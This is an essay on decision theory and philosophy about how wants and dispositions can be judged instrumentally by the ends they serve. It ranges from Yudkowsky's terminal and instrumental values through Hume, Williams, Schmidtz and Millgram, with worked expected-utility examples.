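# Judging preferences and dispositions by the goals they serve

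## Terminal and instrumental values, and how one is derived from the other

To reason instrumentally is to take some ends as given and work out what would serve them. Most such reasoning is about acts, such as which road to take or which medicine to buy. But an agent can also reason this way about its own wants, habits and character traits, because these affect whether it achieves its ends. Someone who wants a friendship to last can ask whether a quick temper helps, and can come to want to be rid of it for the friendship's sake. Philosophers and decision theorists disagree about how far wants and traits can be criticized on these grounds. The subject starts from the difference between wanting a thing for its own sake and wanting it for what it leads to.

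In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on rationality and artificial intelligence, describes a man who wants chocolate. The man plans to drive to a supermarket that sells it, and he needs his keys to open the car door, so he puts them in his pocket. Then the radio reports that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate at the shop. He takes the keys out again and phones for a chocolate pizza. Without needing to be persuaded, he stops wanting the keys, the open door and the drive all at once, but he still wants chocolate.

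A *terminal value* is something an agent wants for its own sake. The *instrumental value* of a thing is the worth it has for an agent because of what the agent expects it to lead to. In the story chocolate is the terminal value and the keys have only instrumental value. (A real shopper probably wants chocolate for the pleasure of eating it, which moves the terminal value one step further along. The story works either way.)

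The EA Forum's *Intrinsic vs. instrumental value*, a short glossary entry, treats "terminal" as another name for the older philosophical term "intrinsic". The two overlap, but the tradition that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) surveys mostly asks what *is good* for its own sake, whereas a terminal value is something an agent *wants* for its own sake, even if it is bad. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard also objected that "intrinsic" suggests value that a thing has through its own inner properties, yet a beautifully enamelled frying pan may be good for its own sake because of the part it plays in people's lives. She contrasts instrumental value with "final" value, which is close to what "terminal" means here.

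A *preference* is a comparison in which an agent ranks X above Y. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) adds that the ranking belongs to the agent, so it does not imply that X is better than Y in some impersonal sense. Preferences can be terminal or instrumental. Whether a woman prefers a load of wood to a crate of bricks depends on whether she means to heat a room, build a shelter or carve a sculpture.

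A *disposition* is a standing tendency to choose in a certain way across many situations, such as keeping promises or taking revenge. Like car keys, it can have instrumental value because of what having it leads to.

*Self-interest grounds* are reasons that appeal only to how well something serves the agent's own ends, which may include the good of other people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* points out that the standard theory of rational choice does not require selfishness. A person can prefer giving money to charity over lavish dinners, or prefer dying to letting his child die. The economist Amartya Sen suggested that each person needs three rankings, one for narrow self-interest, one that adds the pleasure and pain of sympathy, and one for commitments that may conflict with both. Self-interest grounds in the wide sense can draw on everything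 the agent cares about, while the narrow sense counts only the agent's own welfare and is a much more demanding standard. Some arguments about rational character depend on which sense their author means.

### The model

Ordinary English blurs the distinction. "I want to save my sister's life" and "I want to give my sister penicillin" use the same verb. Yudkowsky therefore sets English aside and describes a very simple decision-maker with four parts: a list of possible outcomes, a list of possible actions, a utility function that gives each outcome a number, and a probability for each outcome given each action. The decision-maker scores every action by its *expected utility*, which is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, summed:

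$$EU(A) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid A)\,U(o)$$

It then takes the action with the highest score. U represents terminal values and applies only to outcomes. In this scheme, actions have only expected utility, which comes entirely from the outcomes they make likely.

In the example, the sister has a flesh-eating pneumonia. Her survival has utility 1 and her death has utility 0. Her probability of surviving is 0.9 if she gets penicillin and 0.3 if she doesn't. Giving penicillin therefore has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, and withholding it has an expected utility of 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3, so her brother gives her the drug.

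If the brother comes to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia and that going without it is the cure, we represent the change by swapping the two probabilities. Giving penicillin now scores 0.3, withholding it scores 0.9, and he will fight to keep the drug away from her as hard as he fought to get it. His preference about penicillin has reversed, although his utility function is unchanged and he loves his sister exactly as much as before.

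A shopper who believes that fluoride prevents cavities prefers fluoride toothpaste, and may well lose that preference if she stops believing it. A belief can also change a preference when the thing preferred has no effect on what the belief is about. How much someone wants to win a trip to Florida depends on the weather she expects there, even though winning won't affect the weather. The encyclopedia's entry on preferences describes a model by the decision theorist Richard Jeffrey that covers both cases. The model assigns a fixed value to every complete way the world might be. The desirability of anything less than a complete world is the average value of the worlds in which it holds, weighted by their probability. New information changes the probabilities, and therefore the desirabilities, but not the values of the complete worlds.

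Instrumental preferences depend on terminal preferences as well as beliefs, and the strength of the terminal preferences matters as well as their order. In the encyclopedia's account of expected utility, a walker decides whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Suppose that being dry but burdened is worth 5 to her, being wet 0, and being dry with free hands 10. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she takes it. If the three values are instead 4, 2 and 8, taking it has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so she leaves it. She ranks the outcomes the same way in both cases and expects the same chance of rain. Her choice changes because the difference in value between being wet and being burdened is now only half the difference between being burdened and having free hands, whereas before the two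 differences were equal.

The model also helps with an old argument that everyone is selfish underneath. When a mother says she cares about her son, the cynic answers that she really wants the pleasant belief that he is doing well. If she dies pushing him out of the way of a truck, the cynic replies that she did it because she valued that choice above the others. Yudkowsky points out that the cynic has switched from one claim to another. The first, about utility, is that the only differences between outcomes that matter to her are differences in her own state of mind. The second, about expected utility, is that she picked the action she ranked highest. Every chooser in the model does that, whatever it cares about, so the second claim does not support the first. The mother does have to *imagine* her son alive in order to save him, but she is imagining the boy alive, not a thought about him,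 and his being alive is also what her choice brings about. This does not prove that any particular mother is unselfish, but the fact that people do what they most prefer does not show that they are selfish.

### Chains of means

So far, the model includes no events between an action and its outcome. It represents throwing a rock as leading directly to an apple on the ground, leaving out the rock's flight and its impact with a branch. Instrumental values for intermediate events appear only when the model represents how one event leads to another.

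Take a chain from A to B to C, where A is driving to the pharmacy, B is the sister's getting penicillin, and C is her recovery. Only C figures in the utility function, with a value of 1. Suppose the drive has a 0.8 chance of getting her the drug, and staying at home has none. With the drug she recovers with probability 0.9, without it with probability 0.3. Then:

- getting the drug is worth 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 more than not getting it;
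- the drive is worth 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 more than staying at home.

Comparing the total probabilities of recovery gives the same figure. If the brother drives, she recovers with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78, compared with 0.3 if he stays at home, a difference of 0.48. If he then learns that the pharmacy's stock has expired and has no effect, her chance of recovery with the drug falls to 0.3. The drug then adds no value, so the value of the drive is 0.8 × 0 = 0, as in the example of the earthquake at the supermarket.

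In this sense, instrumental value depends on beliefs about the chain. The brother calculates the 0.6 and the 0.48 from his one terminal value and the probabilities, so they don't represent further things he cares about. Anyone who knew his utility function and his beliefs could calculate them too.

Planners assign values to intermediate steps because there are too many whole sequences of acts to evaluate. Ten possible acts at each of ten steps make ten billion sequences. They instead work backwards from a goal C, finding some B that tends to lead to C and then looking for an A that leads to B, and they store the value of B. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay guessed that brains do this extensively, computing an event's value once, storing it almost as if it were terminal, and seldom recomputing it.

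The shortcut works only if B leads to C in much the same way however B comes about. Getting into the car is a good step towards getting chocolate, but not if you rip off the door with a steam shovel to do it, because the damaged car is a poor way to reach a shop. Programmers call this kind of simplification a leaky abstraction, because the details it hides sometimes matter anyway. When they do, the stored value is misleading and the agent has to go back to the full sum.

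People rarely mistake instrumental values for terminal ones in their own plans, but they do so more often in theory. Yudkowsky gives the example of thinking that a creature which cared only about spreading its genes would starve unless it also had a terminal value for eating. By the same reasoning, a driver going to buy chocolate could not get into the car without a terminal value for opening doors. Organisations make the mistake constantly. In *Lost Purposes* (2007), Yudkowsky recalls a Soviet shoe factory that exceeded its quota by producing large numbers of tiny shoes, and another that reported cut, unassembled leather as a "shoe". One mind can trace value through a dozen intermediate events, but an organisation has to reward what it can measure now. It ends up paying someone for each car door opened, and that person has no stake in whether anyone gets the chocolate. An individual who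 copies a habit without learning the reason for it is in a similar position, like Yudkowsky's swordsman, who learned to parry from a teacher and does not see when the usual parry will fail.

LessWrong, the forum where much of this vocabulary took hold, has a wiki entry warning against adding instrumental values together. If the key, the open door and the drive are each indispensable to getting a bar of chocolate, and the rest of the plan is certain, each is worth as much as the chocolate. Adding their values would count one bar as three. Similarly, a person who lists the merits of some trait ("it makes me reliable, people trust me, I get asked to join things") may be counting one benefit three times, because each merit leads to the next.

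Most means also have several effects. According to the encyclopedia's survey of intrinsic value, philosophers differ over what to call a means with one good effect and one worse effect. Some say it is both instrumentally good and instrumentally bad, while others call it good only if its effects are good overall. Some also count what a means prevents, as when an aspirin stops a pain and does nothing else. The label hardly matters for someone deciding what to do, because the expected-utility sum includes every effect, compared with what would have happened otherwise. It matters more in conversation about character, where "honesty is useful" can mean that honesty has some good effects or that its effects are good overall.

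### Terminal values that lose, and terminal values that hide

It seems an agent can hold a terminal value without wanting it regardless of the consequences. Suppose saving the sister would somehow cause a black hole to swallow the Earth. Her brother would weep and withhold the penicillin. If an agent had to want a terminal value regardless of the consequences, her life would never have been one of his terminal values, which seems plainly wrong.

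The answer is to treat whole histories as outcomes, so that "she recovers and the Earth is destroyed" is a single outcome whose utility has several components. If her recovery contributes 1 and the loss of the Earth contributes −1,000, the history in which he treats her totals −999 and the history in which he does not totals 0, so he withholds the drug. Her recovery still has value to him even though the loss of the Earth outweighs it, which is why he weeps. If her life had been merely instrumental, he would have nothing to weep about, just as the man with the car keys does not mourn the drive he did not take. Socrates makes a similar argument in Plato's *Protagoras*. He says that people condemn the pleasures of food, drink and sex only because of the pain and lost pleasures that come later, and that pleasure itself remains good. This treatment assumes that a utility function splits into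 separate parts, and some of what people care about may not. But we don't need exact figures to distinguish a value that is outweighed from the absence of one.

Finding out which values are terminal is harder. One method is to keep asking why something is good until the only answer is that it just is. For example, helping people in need is good because it meets their needs, and meeting their needs is good because it pleases them. The method takes more work with real opinions. A man might want to ban guns to reduce crime, but reducing crime is not a terminal value for him either, since he cares about crime because it destroys lives and happiness. His opponent may share all these values and also prize freedom, which might be terminal for her or might be a means to something she has never spelled out. Another method is to pose dilemmas, such as asking whether someone would still want X if it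 no longer led to Y. Yudkowsky recommends dilemmas but also distrusts them, because a badly built one misleads. He concludes that people do not know their own values and can discover them only through "error-prone projects of cognitive archaeology".

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on desire gives some reasons why it is so hard to work out which wants are terminal. One want can be both terminal and instrumental. A father wants his child to do well for the child's own sake, and also because he would lose sleep otherwise. If he became a sound sleeper, he would still have the first reason. Other wants look instrumental but are not quite. A man who values civility wants to hold his tongue when a drunk wakes him at night. Holding his tongue is an instance of being civil, not a cause of later civility. Philosophers call this want a realizer desire, and the person who has it can find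 it hard to tell apart from a terminal one.

An instrumental want can also become terminal. The philosopher Timothy Schroeder proposes that an infant at first wants a full stomach and a dry bottom, finds that its mother's presence goes with both, and through ordinary reward learning comes to want her presence for itself. If he is right, how a want began does not settle whether it is instrumental or terminal now. Someone who wants car keys only to get chocolate stops wanting them when the chocolate is gone, but a want that has become terminal persists even after the person is shown that it no longer serves its original goal. Such a want therefore can't be removed by instrumental criticism. David Hume, on the usual reading, thought this limit was general, and that beliefs can affect what people want as a means but not what they want for itself.

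### Does the distinction fit real minds?

Some people doubt that human beings have terminal values at all. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay explained the doubt by comparing people to a chess program, which looks some moves ahead, scores the positions it reaches and works backwards. Those positions are "terminal" only because the program stopped calculating there. In human life the game never ends, so perhaps everything people value is instrumental, and a "terminal value" is merely the place where somebody stopped thinking. Another commenter replied that only wins, losses and draws are terminal in chess. The scores at the edge of the search estimate how likely those results are, and there would be nothing to estimate if no result counted as winning. Whether a value is terminal depends on what the agent prefers, not on where its calculation stopped.

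The reply is right about chess, where the rules define winning. It is less convincing about people, whose ends are not set by any rules, and the philosophical versions of the doubt concern people's ends. John Dewey held that an end in one setting is a means in another, so a timeless list of ends is a mistake. Monroe Beardsley went further and argued that all value is extrinsic, partly on the ground that nobody could ever know that a thing had intrinsic value. The encyclopedia's survey answers that everything valuable may well have some value as a means, but some of it could also have intrinsic value. And even if Beardsley is right that nobody could know whether a thing has intrinsic value, it does not follow that nothing has it.

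That rebuts the claim that the distinction makes no sense, but it does not show that a human mind contains anything like a utility function. Yudkowsky does not think the mind stores one in readable form, and he describes the human goal system as a mishmash in which nearly everything feels conditionally valuable. The distinction seems to be exact in the model but approximate in people, which is usually good enough. To criticise a habit, one needs an end that the person is not prepared to give up in the present discussion and a belief about how the habit affects it. The end need not be terminal. A woman who wants to keep her job can ask whether her sarcasm helps without first working out why she wants the job. The approximation does cause trouble when she partly values a trait for itself. Its bad effects may then be decisive or may be one consideration among several, and she may not know which.

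### Three questions about a disposition

Agents have wants about their own wants, and most of these are instrumental. The encyclopedia's entry on desire gives the example of a sleeper who wants to yell at a drunken reveller in the street but also wants not to act on that want, because he does not want rocks thrown at his window. Suppose, with invented figures, that he is disposed to yell and that there are ten noisy nights a year. On eight of them, yelling clears the street and gains him 1 unit of whatever he cares about. On the other two, it brings a rock and loses him 6 units. Staying quiet never gains or loses him anything.

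Over a year the disposition brings him 8 − 12 = −4, so it does not serve his ends. The sum covers every night on which the disposition operates, not only the eight successes, which are probably what he remembers.

Whether he should get rid of the disposition depends on further facts, such as whether he can change and how much effort it would take. If training himself to lie quiet takes a one-time effort of 10 units, it is worthwhile only if he will live on that street for more than two and a half years. A disposition can be bad for its owner and still not be worth removing, and a good one can take too much effort to acquire.

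*Is it rational to act on the disposition?* Suppose he has done the training and is now disposed to lie quiet, which is the better disposition. One night he looks out and sees that the revellers have nothing to throw. Yelling would gain him 1 unit, but his new disposition keeps him in bed. Staying in bed may be a small mistake that comes with a good habit, or it may be rational because the habit is rational.

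The philosopher David Gauthier argued that people who always try to maximise their own utility are likely to end up with less of it than people who keep mutually beneficial agreements, because others will often make such agreements only with people who keep them. Stephen Darwall, discussing this argument, distinguishes assessing a disposition from assessing an act. Gauthier's premise is about which disposition most benefits the person who has it, counting the offers that others make to such a person. Someone can accept this premise and still ask whether it is rational to keep an agreement once the other side has done its part.

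## What reasoning can correct while the ends stay fixed

In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), Hume argued that reasoning alone never moves anyone to act. A merchant adds up his accounts to learn what sum will pay a debt, but knowing the total would not move him to act if he did not care about paying. The motive comes from a passion, Hume's word for any desire or emotion, and reasoning only directs it by showing what causes what.

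Hume thought that reasoning cannot block a passion either, because a passion, unlike a belief, does not represent the world and so cannot be false. An angry man is in a certain state, just as he is when he is thirsty or more than five feet tall, and his anger can no more be false than his height can. For Hume a conflict with reason is a conflict with truth, so a passion conflicts with reason only through some belief that accompanies it. We can therefore call a passion unreasonable only when it rests on a false supposition or leads someone to choose means that are insufficient for the end. Even then, he added, the fault strictly lies in the judgement.

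Suppose a man would rather see the whole world destroyed than suffer a scratch on his finger. If he knows what the destruction involves and how to avoid the scratch, he has made no mistake about the facts or the means, and Hume allows no other kind of mistake here. Hume isn't recommending the preference, and we can still call the man monstrous, but his reasoning is in order. Hume adds that it is not contrary to reason to choose one's own total ruin to spare a stranger the least uneasiness, or to prefer what one admits is one's own lesser good. The last example matters most here because it shows that Hume does not treat looking after oneself as a demand of reason. Self-interest can therefore count against a habit only because the person already has ends that the habit damages.

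The argument depends on the claim that passions represent nothing. Elijah Millgram (1991), in *Instrumental and Non-Instrumental Practical Reasoning*, traced Hume's picture of practical reasoning to his background views about what mental states contain. Fear seems to be a counterexample. Wallace and Kiesewetter (2024), in *Practical Reason*, observe that it is out of place to fear something one knows to be harmless, which suggests that fear represents its object as dangerous and can be mistaken. This probably makes some emotions open to direct criticism, but it is much weaker evidence that someone can be wrong about what to want for its own sake.

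### Five kinds of mistake

An agent can find at least five kinds of mistake without questioning any of its ultimate ends.

A want can rest on a false belief. Hume's example is a man who wants a fruit because he thinks it's delicious, and stops wanting it when a friend convinces him that it isn't.

A means can be insufficient, as when a man who wants his sister's forgiveness sends her flowers and she is waiting for an apology.

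A means can also achieve one end while doing too much damage to another. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013), someone who ought to take a job in Alaska could fly there, but the flight costs more than the job would pay, and they could travel free on a merchant ship.

A habit can persist after it stops serving its purpose. A woman who got up at night to check a faulty lock may keep doing so for years after a locksmith replaces it.

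Finally, someone's attitudes can be incoherent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) describes a shopper who intends to buy groceries today and believes she must get on her bike now to do so, yet does not intend to get on it.

Hume's own account covers only false beliefs and insufficient means. A traveller may know what a flight costs and buy the ticket without any false belief. The other things he wants the money for still count against buying it. Wallace and Kiesewetter say that philosophers in Hume's tradition usually allow for criticism of a single end in this way. For example, someone's desire for leisure can give way because satisfying it would frustrate ambitions that matter more to him. The woman with the new lock may not have a false belief either, since she would say the lock is sound if asked. Because no belief supports her habit, correcting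 her beliefs won't remove it, and she will have to retrain herself.

These kinds of mistake can be turned into a checking procedure. Take a freelance translator who insists on answering every work message within the hour, evenings included. (The figures are invented.)

1. She asks what the preference is for. If no client cared how fast she replied, she would happily wait until morning, so the preference is instrumental and the end behind it is her income. Her other relevant ends are her evenings with her daughter and a novel that she is translating.
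2. She checks the belief behind it, which is that slow replies lose work. Last spring her phone stopped working for three months and she answered evening enquiries the next morning. Of 30 enquiries, 26 became jobs. In the previous three months, with quick replies, it was 27 out of 30. One job could be luck, but she has no better evidence, and the effect is clearly smaller than she had feared.
3. She checks how the means works. The lost job came from a newspaper that sends out articles at eight and needs a taker that night. As far as she can tell, quick replies win the newspaper's work and make no difference to anyone else.
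4. She counts the cost to her other ends. A job is worth 6 units to her. Watching the phone costs her 0.3 units an evening, and there are 60 working evenings in a quarter, which makes 18. Compared with replying in the morning, the habit brings her 6 − 18 = −12.
5. She asks when the habit began. At the time she had two clients, both in a distant time zone, and losing either would have meant missing the rent. Neither writes to her any more, which explains why the habit feels more necessary than it is.
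6. She looks for incoherence. She intends to finish the novel by June and believes that she will manage it only if she resolves now to keep most evenings free, but she has not resolved to do so. She has to change something: the deadline, the belief or her plans for the evenings.
7. She compares alternatives. An alert for the newspaper alone would disturb about five evenings a quarter, at a cost of 1.5 units, and would keep the 6. That comes to +4.5, against 0 for replying in the morning and −12 for the old habit.

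So she sets up the alert and keeps the other evenings free. She never asked whether she ought to care about her daughter, the novel or her income. Suppose she had discovered in the first step that she also valued promptness for its own sake, and that the alert would not satisfy her. The old habit would then be the better choice if promptness was worth more than 16.5 units a quarter to her, and the procedure could not show that she valued it too highly.

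### When a means is not worth taking

The translator compared whole options. An option can be a means to one of my ends and still not be worth taking. Rules that say a reason for an end is also a reason for the means to it are called principles of transmission, and simple versions go wrong in several ways. Even the best means to an end may not be the one to take. In *Instrumental Rationality*, Way imagines someone for whom flying is the best way to get from London to Paris, but for whom a slower route might be the rational choice because it would let them visit friends.

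In a case from Ryan Millsap, used in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kenny has reason to bake both a loaf and a cake for a display on Marie Antoinette. Baking a giant loaf is a sure way to bake a loaf, but it uses all the flour and leaves none for the cake. The giant loaf is therefore a means to baking a loaf, which is a means to the display, yet it makes the display impossible. Suppose the complete display is worth 10 and a loaf alone is worth 2, and that after baking an ordinary loaf Kenny has a 0.9 chance of managing the cake. The ordinary loaf then has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2, and the giant loaf has 2. Kenny goes wrong only if he treats baking a loaf as valuable no matter how he does it.

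If reasons pass to both necessary and sufficient means, we get the stranger result that a reason to post a letter gives you a reason to burn it. To post it, you must do at least one of two things, post it or burn it, and burning it is sufficient for doing at least one of them. Expected utility doesn't give this result, because a burnt letter has no chance of arriving.

Professor Procrastinate, whom the philosophers Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter invented in 1986, is invited to review a book. The best outcome is that he accepts and writes the review, which he is able to do. The second best is that he declines. The worst is that he accepts and never writes it, which is very probably what would happen if he accepted. Accepting is a necessary means to the review, so by the simple rule it is worth doing. Suppose a finished review is worth 10, declining 4, and a promised review that never arrives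 0. If the chance that he would write it is 0.1, accepting has an expected utility of 1, so he should decline. Professor Dispatch is in the same position but would write the review with probability 0.9, so accepting has an expected utility of 9 and he should accept. Accepting and declining are equally good when the probability is 0.4.

This calculation treats the writing as something Procrastinate predicts, although he also controls it. If "accept and write" is one of his options, it scores 10 and beats declining. Expected utility ranks the options we list, but it doesn't determine which options belong on the list. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics*, the dispute is over whether facts about what an agent would freely do help determine what he ought to do. Actualists think they do. The actualists Jackson and Pargetter concluded that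 Procrastinate ought to decline and also that he ought to accept and write, although he cannot do both. Benjamin Kiesewetter objected that if someone ought to do each of two things, it must be possible for him to do both.

Jackson and Pargetter answered this sort of worry in a passage that *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) quotes. They say Procrastinate ought to decline only because he would not write the review. If he did accept and write it, this reason would no longer apply, and he would have done everything he ought. White (2016), in *Transmission Failures*, also rejects Kiesewetter's defence of the rule that we ought to take the necessary means to what we ought to do, arguing that it relies on principles that are too strong without qualification.

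How someone should treat his own character when reasoning depends on which decision he is making. When Procrastinate answers this invitation, it seems wise for him to take his habit of procrastinating as given and decline. But when he considers whether to work on the habit, he should count all the invitations he could sensibly accept without it.

A means can also be superfluous. Suppose a doctor is certain to give a patient Drug 1, which will relieve his pain. If she added Drug 2, it would first neutralise Drug 1 and then combine with it to form a third drug, which would relieve the pain. The patient gets relief either way, so Drug 2 adds nothing to expected utility, even though it would help to cause the relief and so looks like a means to it. Any drawback, however small, would make giving it the worse choice. The encyclopedia takes this as a sign that the doctor has no reason to give Drug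 2, since a real reason would outweigh a small enough drawback. In *Ends to Means*, Bedke defines an act as a means to an end to the extent that it makes the end more likely than the worst thing the agent could do would. If the worst the doctor could do is withhold both drugs, then giving Drug 1 alone and giving both drugs are means to relief to the same degree.

Some disagreements are about reasons that would never affect a choice. A man could end his hunger pangs by eating a sandwich or by killing himself. Some philosophers say he therefore has a reason to kill himself, and that this sounds absurd only because the reason is too heavily outweighed to be worth mentioning. Others say he has no such reason. Both sides agree that he should eat the sandwich, and an expected-utility calculation gives the same totals on either view.

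A more serious question is whether people must maximise expected utility at all. Wallace and Kiesewetter list several grounds for doubt. People who seem rational often settle for an option that is good enough, stick to plans without constantly recalculating them, and in some cases give extra weight to avoiding bad outcomes. Defenders of maximising reply that the model can accommodate all this, but they disagree among themselves about which desires to count. Many would exclude a desire that depends on a false belief, which fits Hume's view, but excluding a desire because its object is bad would abandon that view.

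### Local and global coherence

The shopper who will not get on her bike is *means-end incoherent*. She intends an end and believes that she will achieve it only if she intends a certain means, but she does not intend that means. The definition is narrow. Someone who intends to go to Alaska can refuse to fly, because she may be planning to go by sea. A dentist who intends to pull a tooth must intend to use her instruments, but she need not intend the pain she knows she will cause. A new doctoral student need not yet intend to hand in the final paperwork for her degree if she trusts herself to do it when the time comes. The philosopher Joseph Raz noted that opportunities for this kind of incoherence may be very rare.

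Merely wanting something commits a person to less than intending it. In Way's example, a writer wants to finish a paper tonight and to see a film at its last showing. He can't do both, so it would be irrational to intend both, but he can rationally want both.

Showing that someone is incoherent does not establish how she should fix it. A student may intend to pass a class and believe that she can pass only by cheating. It does not follow that she ought to cheat, since she can also give up on passing or discover that her belief is wrong. But we can detect incoherence with very little information. If someone intends to go to medical school, believes that she must take the entrance exam, and does not intend to take it, we can see that something is wrong without knowing whether medicine would suit her or what her chances are. Philosophers dispute whether we have any reason to be coherent for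 its own sake.

So far this concerns *local* coherence, the fit between one intention, the beliefs that bear on it and the means. *Global* coherence is the fit among all of a person's attitudes. Suppose a smoker wants health more than anything else. Out of habit he decides to have a cigarette, believes he must light it, and intends to light it. He is locally coherent because these attitudes fit one another, but they don't fit what he wants most. If he had decided to smoke and then refused to light up, he would have been locally incoherent but healthier. A bad habit can therefore last for decades without any local incoherence, and someone who only checks each act against the intention behind it will never notice the problem.

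A drinker who wants a gin and tonic more than anything else has mixed tonic with petrol, which she believes is gin, and is about to drink it. Her strongest desire, her beliefs and her intentions all fit together, so she is coherent both locally and globally. Comparing her attitudes with one another would not help, because her mistake is about what was in the bottle. She has a reason to drink if reasons depend on what an agent believes, but not if they depend on her actual circumstances. In *Internal and External Reasons*, Bernard Williams (1979) discussed the same mistake and took the second view, while granting that the drinker acts rationally relative to a false belief.

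### Are the ends simply given?

In *Instrumentalism*, Fehige (2001) defines instrumentalism as the doctrine that people can choose means more or less rationally, but that ends are neither rational nor irrational. Everything above is compatible with this doctrine. Several philosophers have argued that reasoning can do more than guide the choice of means, though some of what they describe is a better account of means.

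Williams begins close to Hume, holding that a person has a reason to do something only if it connects with what already moves him, which includes his loyalties, projects and emotional habits as well as his desires. Williams later described the connection as a sound deliberative route from those motives to the act. He thought deliberation could involve much more than finding what would bring about an end. A person can fit several ends into a week by taking them in a sensible order. When two ends clash, he can consider which matters more to him. Imagining an outcome more concretely can also remove his desire for it or create a new desire.

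Putting ends in order is plainly reasoning about means, and weighing them takes the ends as given. Imagination is harder to classify. Suppose a man has wanted for years to live alone on an island, for its own sake. One afternoon he pictures a wet February there in detail and loses the desire. If he had false beliefs about island life, Hume's account covers the case. If he knew all the facts but had never pictured them, whether he lost an end depends on how ends are defined. An instrumentalist can use Fehige's account, on which, roughly, something is dear to a person if she would be pleased by it when she was fully and vividly aware of it. By that test, living on the island was never one of the man's ends, and he learned that afternoon what his ends were. If an end is instead whatever someone steadily pursues, then living on the island was one of his ends, and he lost it by thinking.

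On either definition, Williams's route has to start from something the person cares about. His example is Henry James's character Owen Wingrave, whose family urges him to join the army because his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life. Williams thinks that if none of Owen's motives would lead him to enlist after sound deliberation, he has no reason to enlist, and calling him irrational is bluff.

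Many ends are too vague to act on until someone makes them more definite. In the interview *Practical Rationality and Division of Labor*, Millgram calls philosophers who build on this idea specificationists. Williams's example is a person who wants entertainment and works out what would make an evening entertaining. In *Choosing Ends*, Schmidtz (2008) denies that this amounts to deliberating about ends. A man can pick a tie to go with his suit without asking whether the suit is a good idea, and he can choose a two-mile run as his exercise without asking whether to exercise.

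Schmidtz is right about ties and running, where the wider end already determines what counts as success. Other ends leave more open. Suppose a man wants to be a good father but has never considered what that involves. He decides that it means protecting his son, and later that it also means letting him fail at things. His original want did not settle how to balance the two. Another man could start with the same vague want, reach a different balance, and rank the same two childhoods in the opposite order. This looks like reasoning about ends, although it is guided mostly by the other things each man cares about. Cammack, in *Aristotle's Denial of Deliberation about Ends*, would not call it deliberation in Aristotle's sense. She argues that he meant it literally when he said that we do not deliberate about ends, because he reserved deliberation for practical matters in our power and thought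 that our ends come from nature. He could still allow other kinds of reflection on ends, including the kind that specifies them.

Schmidtz's own proposal concerns how people acquire ends. As a teenager, Kate does not know what she wants to do with her life, but she wants to settle on a career. She chooses surgery and in time pursues it for its own sake. Schmidtz calls the teenage goal a *maieutic* end, from the Greek for midwifery, because she achieves it by coming to have another end. He denies that this makes surgery a mere means to having a career, because her reason for *choosing* an end can differ from her later reason for *pursuing* it. If she operated only for prestige and stopped caring about prestige, she would have no reason left to operate. But once she has settled on a career, she has achieved her teenage goal and still has a reason to operate, since she now pursues surgery for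 its own sake.

Schmidtz extends the idea to nearly all of a person's ends. People need things to live for, and having them strengthens the will to survive. Surviving, in turn, lets people pursue those things. Every end therefore has some justification, and Schmidtz concludes that none has to be taken as given. This justification doesn't favor particular ends, though, since many careers could give Kate something to live for. To choose among them, she has to consider what else she wants, such as being good at what she does. That wish counts against the jazz guitar, because her friends find her playing intolerable.

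This proposal conflicts least with Hume's view, because it uses only means-end reasoning. Schmidtz claims only that final ends can be rational as choices, and leaves open whether they can be rational in themselves. Kate has reasoned about *which* ends to acquire, and has judged them by ends she already had.

Millgram rejects instrumentalism outright. "I want it!" is a childish reason, he says, and adults learn what matters from disappointment and pleasant surprise, a process he calls practical induction. He went into philosophy expecting to establish results that later philosophers could build on. He came to think that there were no such results, but he also discovered that attempting them, and dismantling other people's, was worthwhile because it helped him understand the problems much better. In his earlier dissertation, he defended the related method of attending to pleasure to find out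 which things are desirable in themselves. He also argued there that learning what the objects of one's desires really are can show that they are incompatible, and that love and friendship have a role in rationally adjusting ends.

An instrumentalist can describe the philosophy example differently. Perhaps Millgram wanted understanding all along and learned that philosophy was a good way to get it, in which case he corrected a belief about means. The example shows more only if his satisfaction is evidence that philosophy is worth pursuing, not just a sign that it satisfied a desire he already had. If it is, people can be mistaken about their ultimate ends, and Hume was wrong. But the example does not settle which description is correct.

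Millgram also argues that people cannot be born with the right goals. A migrating bird can manage with a desire to fly south that starts before winter, because its surroundings change in the same way every year. People, however, move between specialised occupations that did not exist when their instincts evolved. This is a good argument that people need some way to acquire new ends, but a weaker one that they must do so by finding out what is worth wanting, since Kate acquired a new end by asking what would serve the ends she had.

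His practical advice does not depend on who is right about this. He suggests that before pursuing something large, a person can try the parts of it that are likely to disappoint her. Someone who dreams of owning a restaurant could spend a month working late shifts in a kitchen. If she hates it, she has learned either that the restaurant would not give her what she wanted or that it was not worth wanting, and she can drop the plan without knowing which.

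## How a disposition can work against the person who has it

The translator's habit cost her something even on evenings when nobody wrote, and a sum that covered only her replies would have missed this.

A disposition affects its owner through the acts it produces. When the sleeper yelled at revellers, some nights they quieted down and some nights they threw rocks. A disposition also changes how people treat someone they know to have it, sometimes before she has done anything. And having it can take up attention, cause worry or spoil spontaneity, even if she never has occasion to act on it. Each kind of effect can also be good. People invite a man they know to be generous, and someone who loves birds enjoys a walk even when she sees none.

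So we have to compare a whole life with the disposition to a whole life with each alternative. Write D for the disposition and h for a complete course that her life might take. The expected value of having D is then

$$V(D) = \sum_{h} P(h \mid D)\,U(h)$$

where P(h | D) is the probability of that course if she has D, and U(h) is its value by the ends she has now. D works against her if she could have some other disposition with a higher V. It is worth changing if the difference also repays the effort of changing. The alternative always has to be some definite disposition, because a woman who stops being vengeful will still do something when people insult her, and V depends on what she does.

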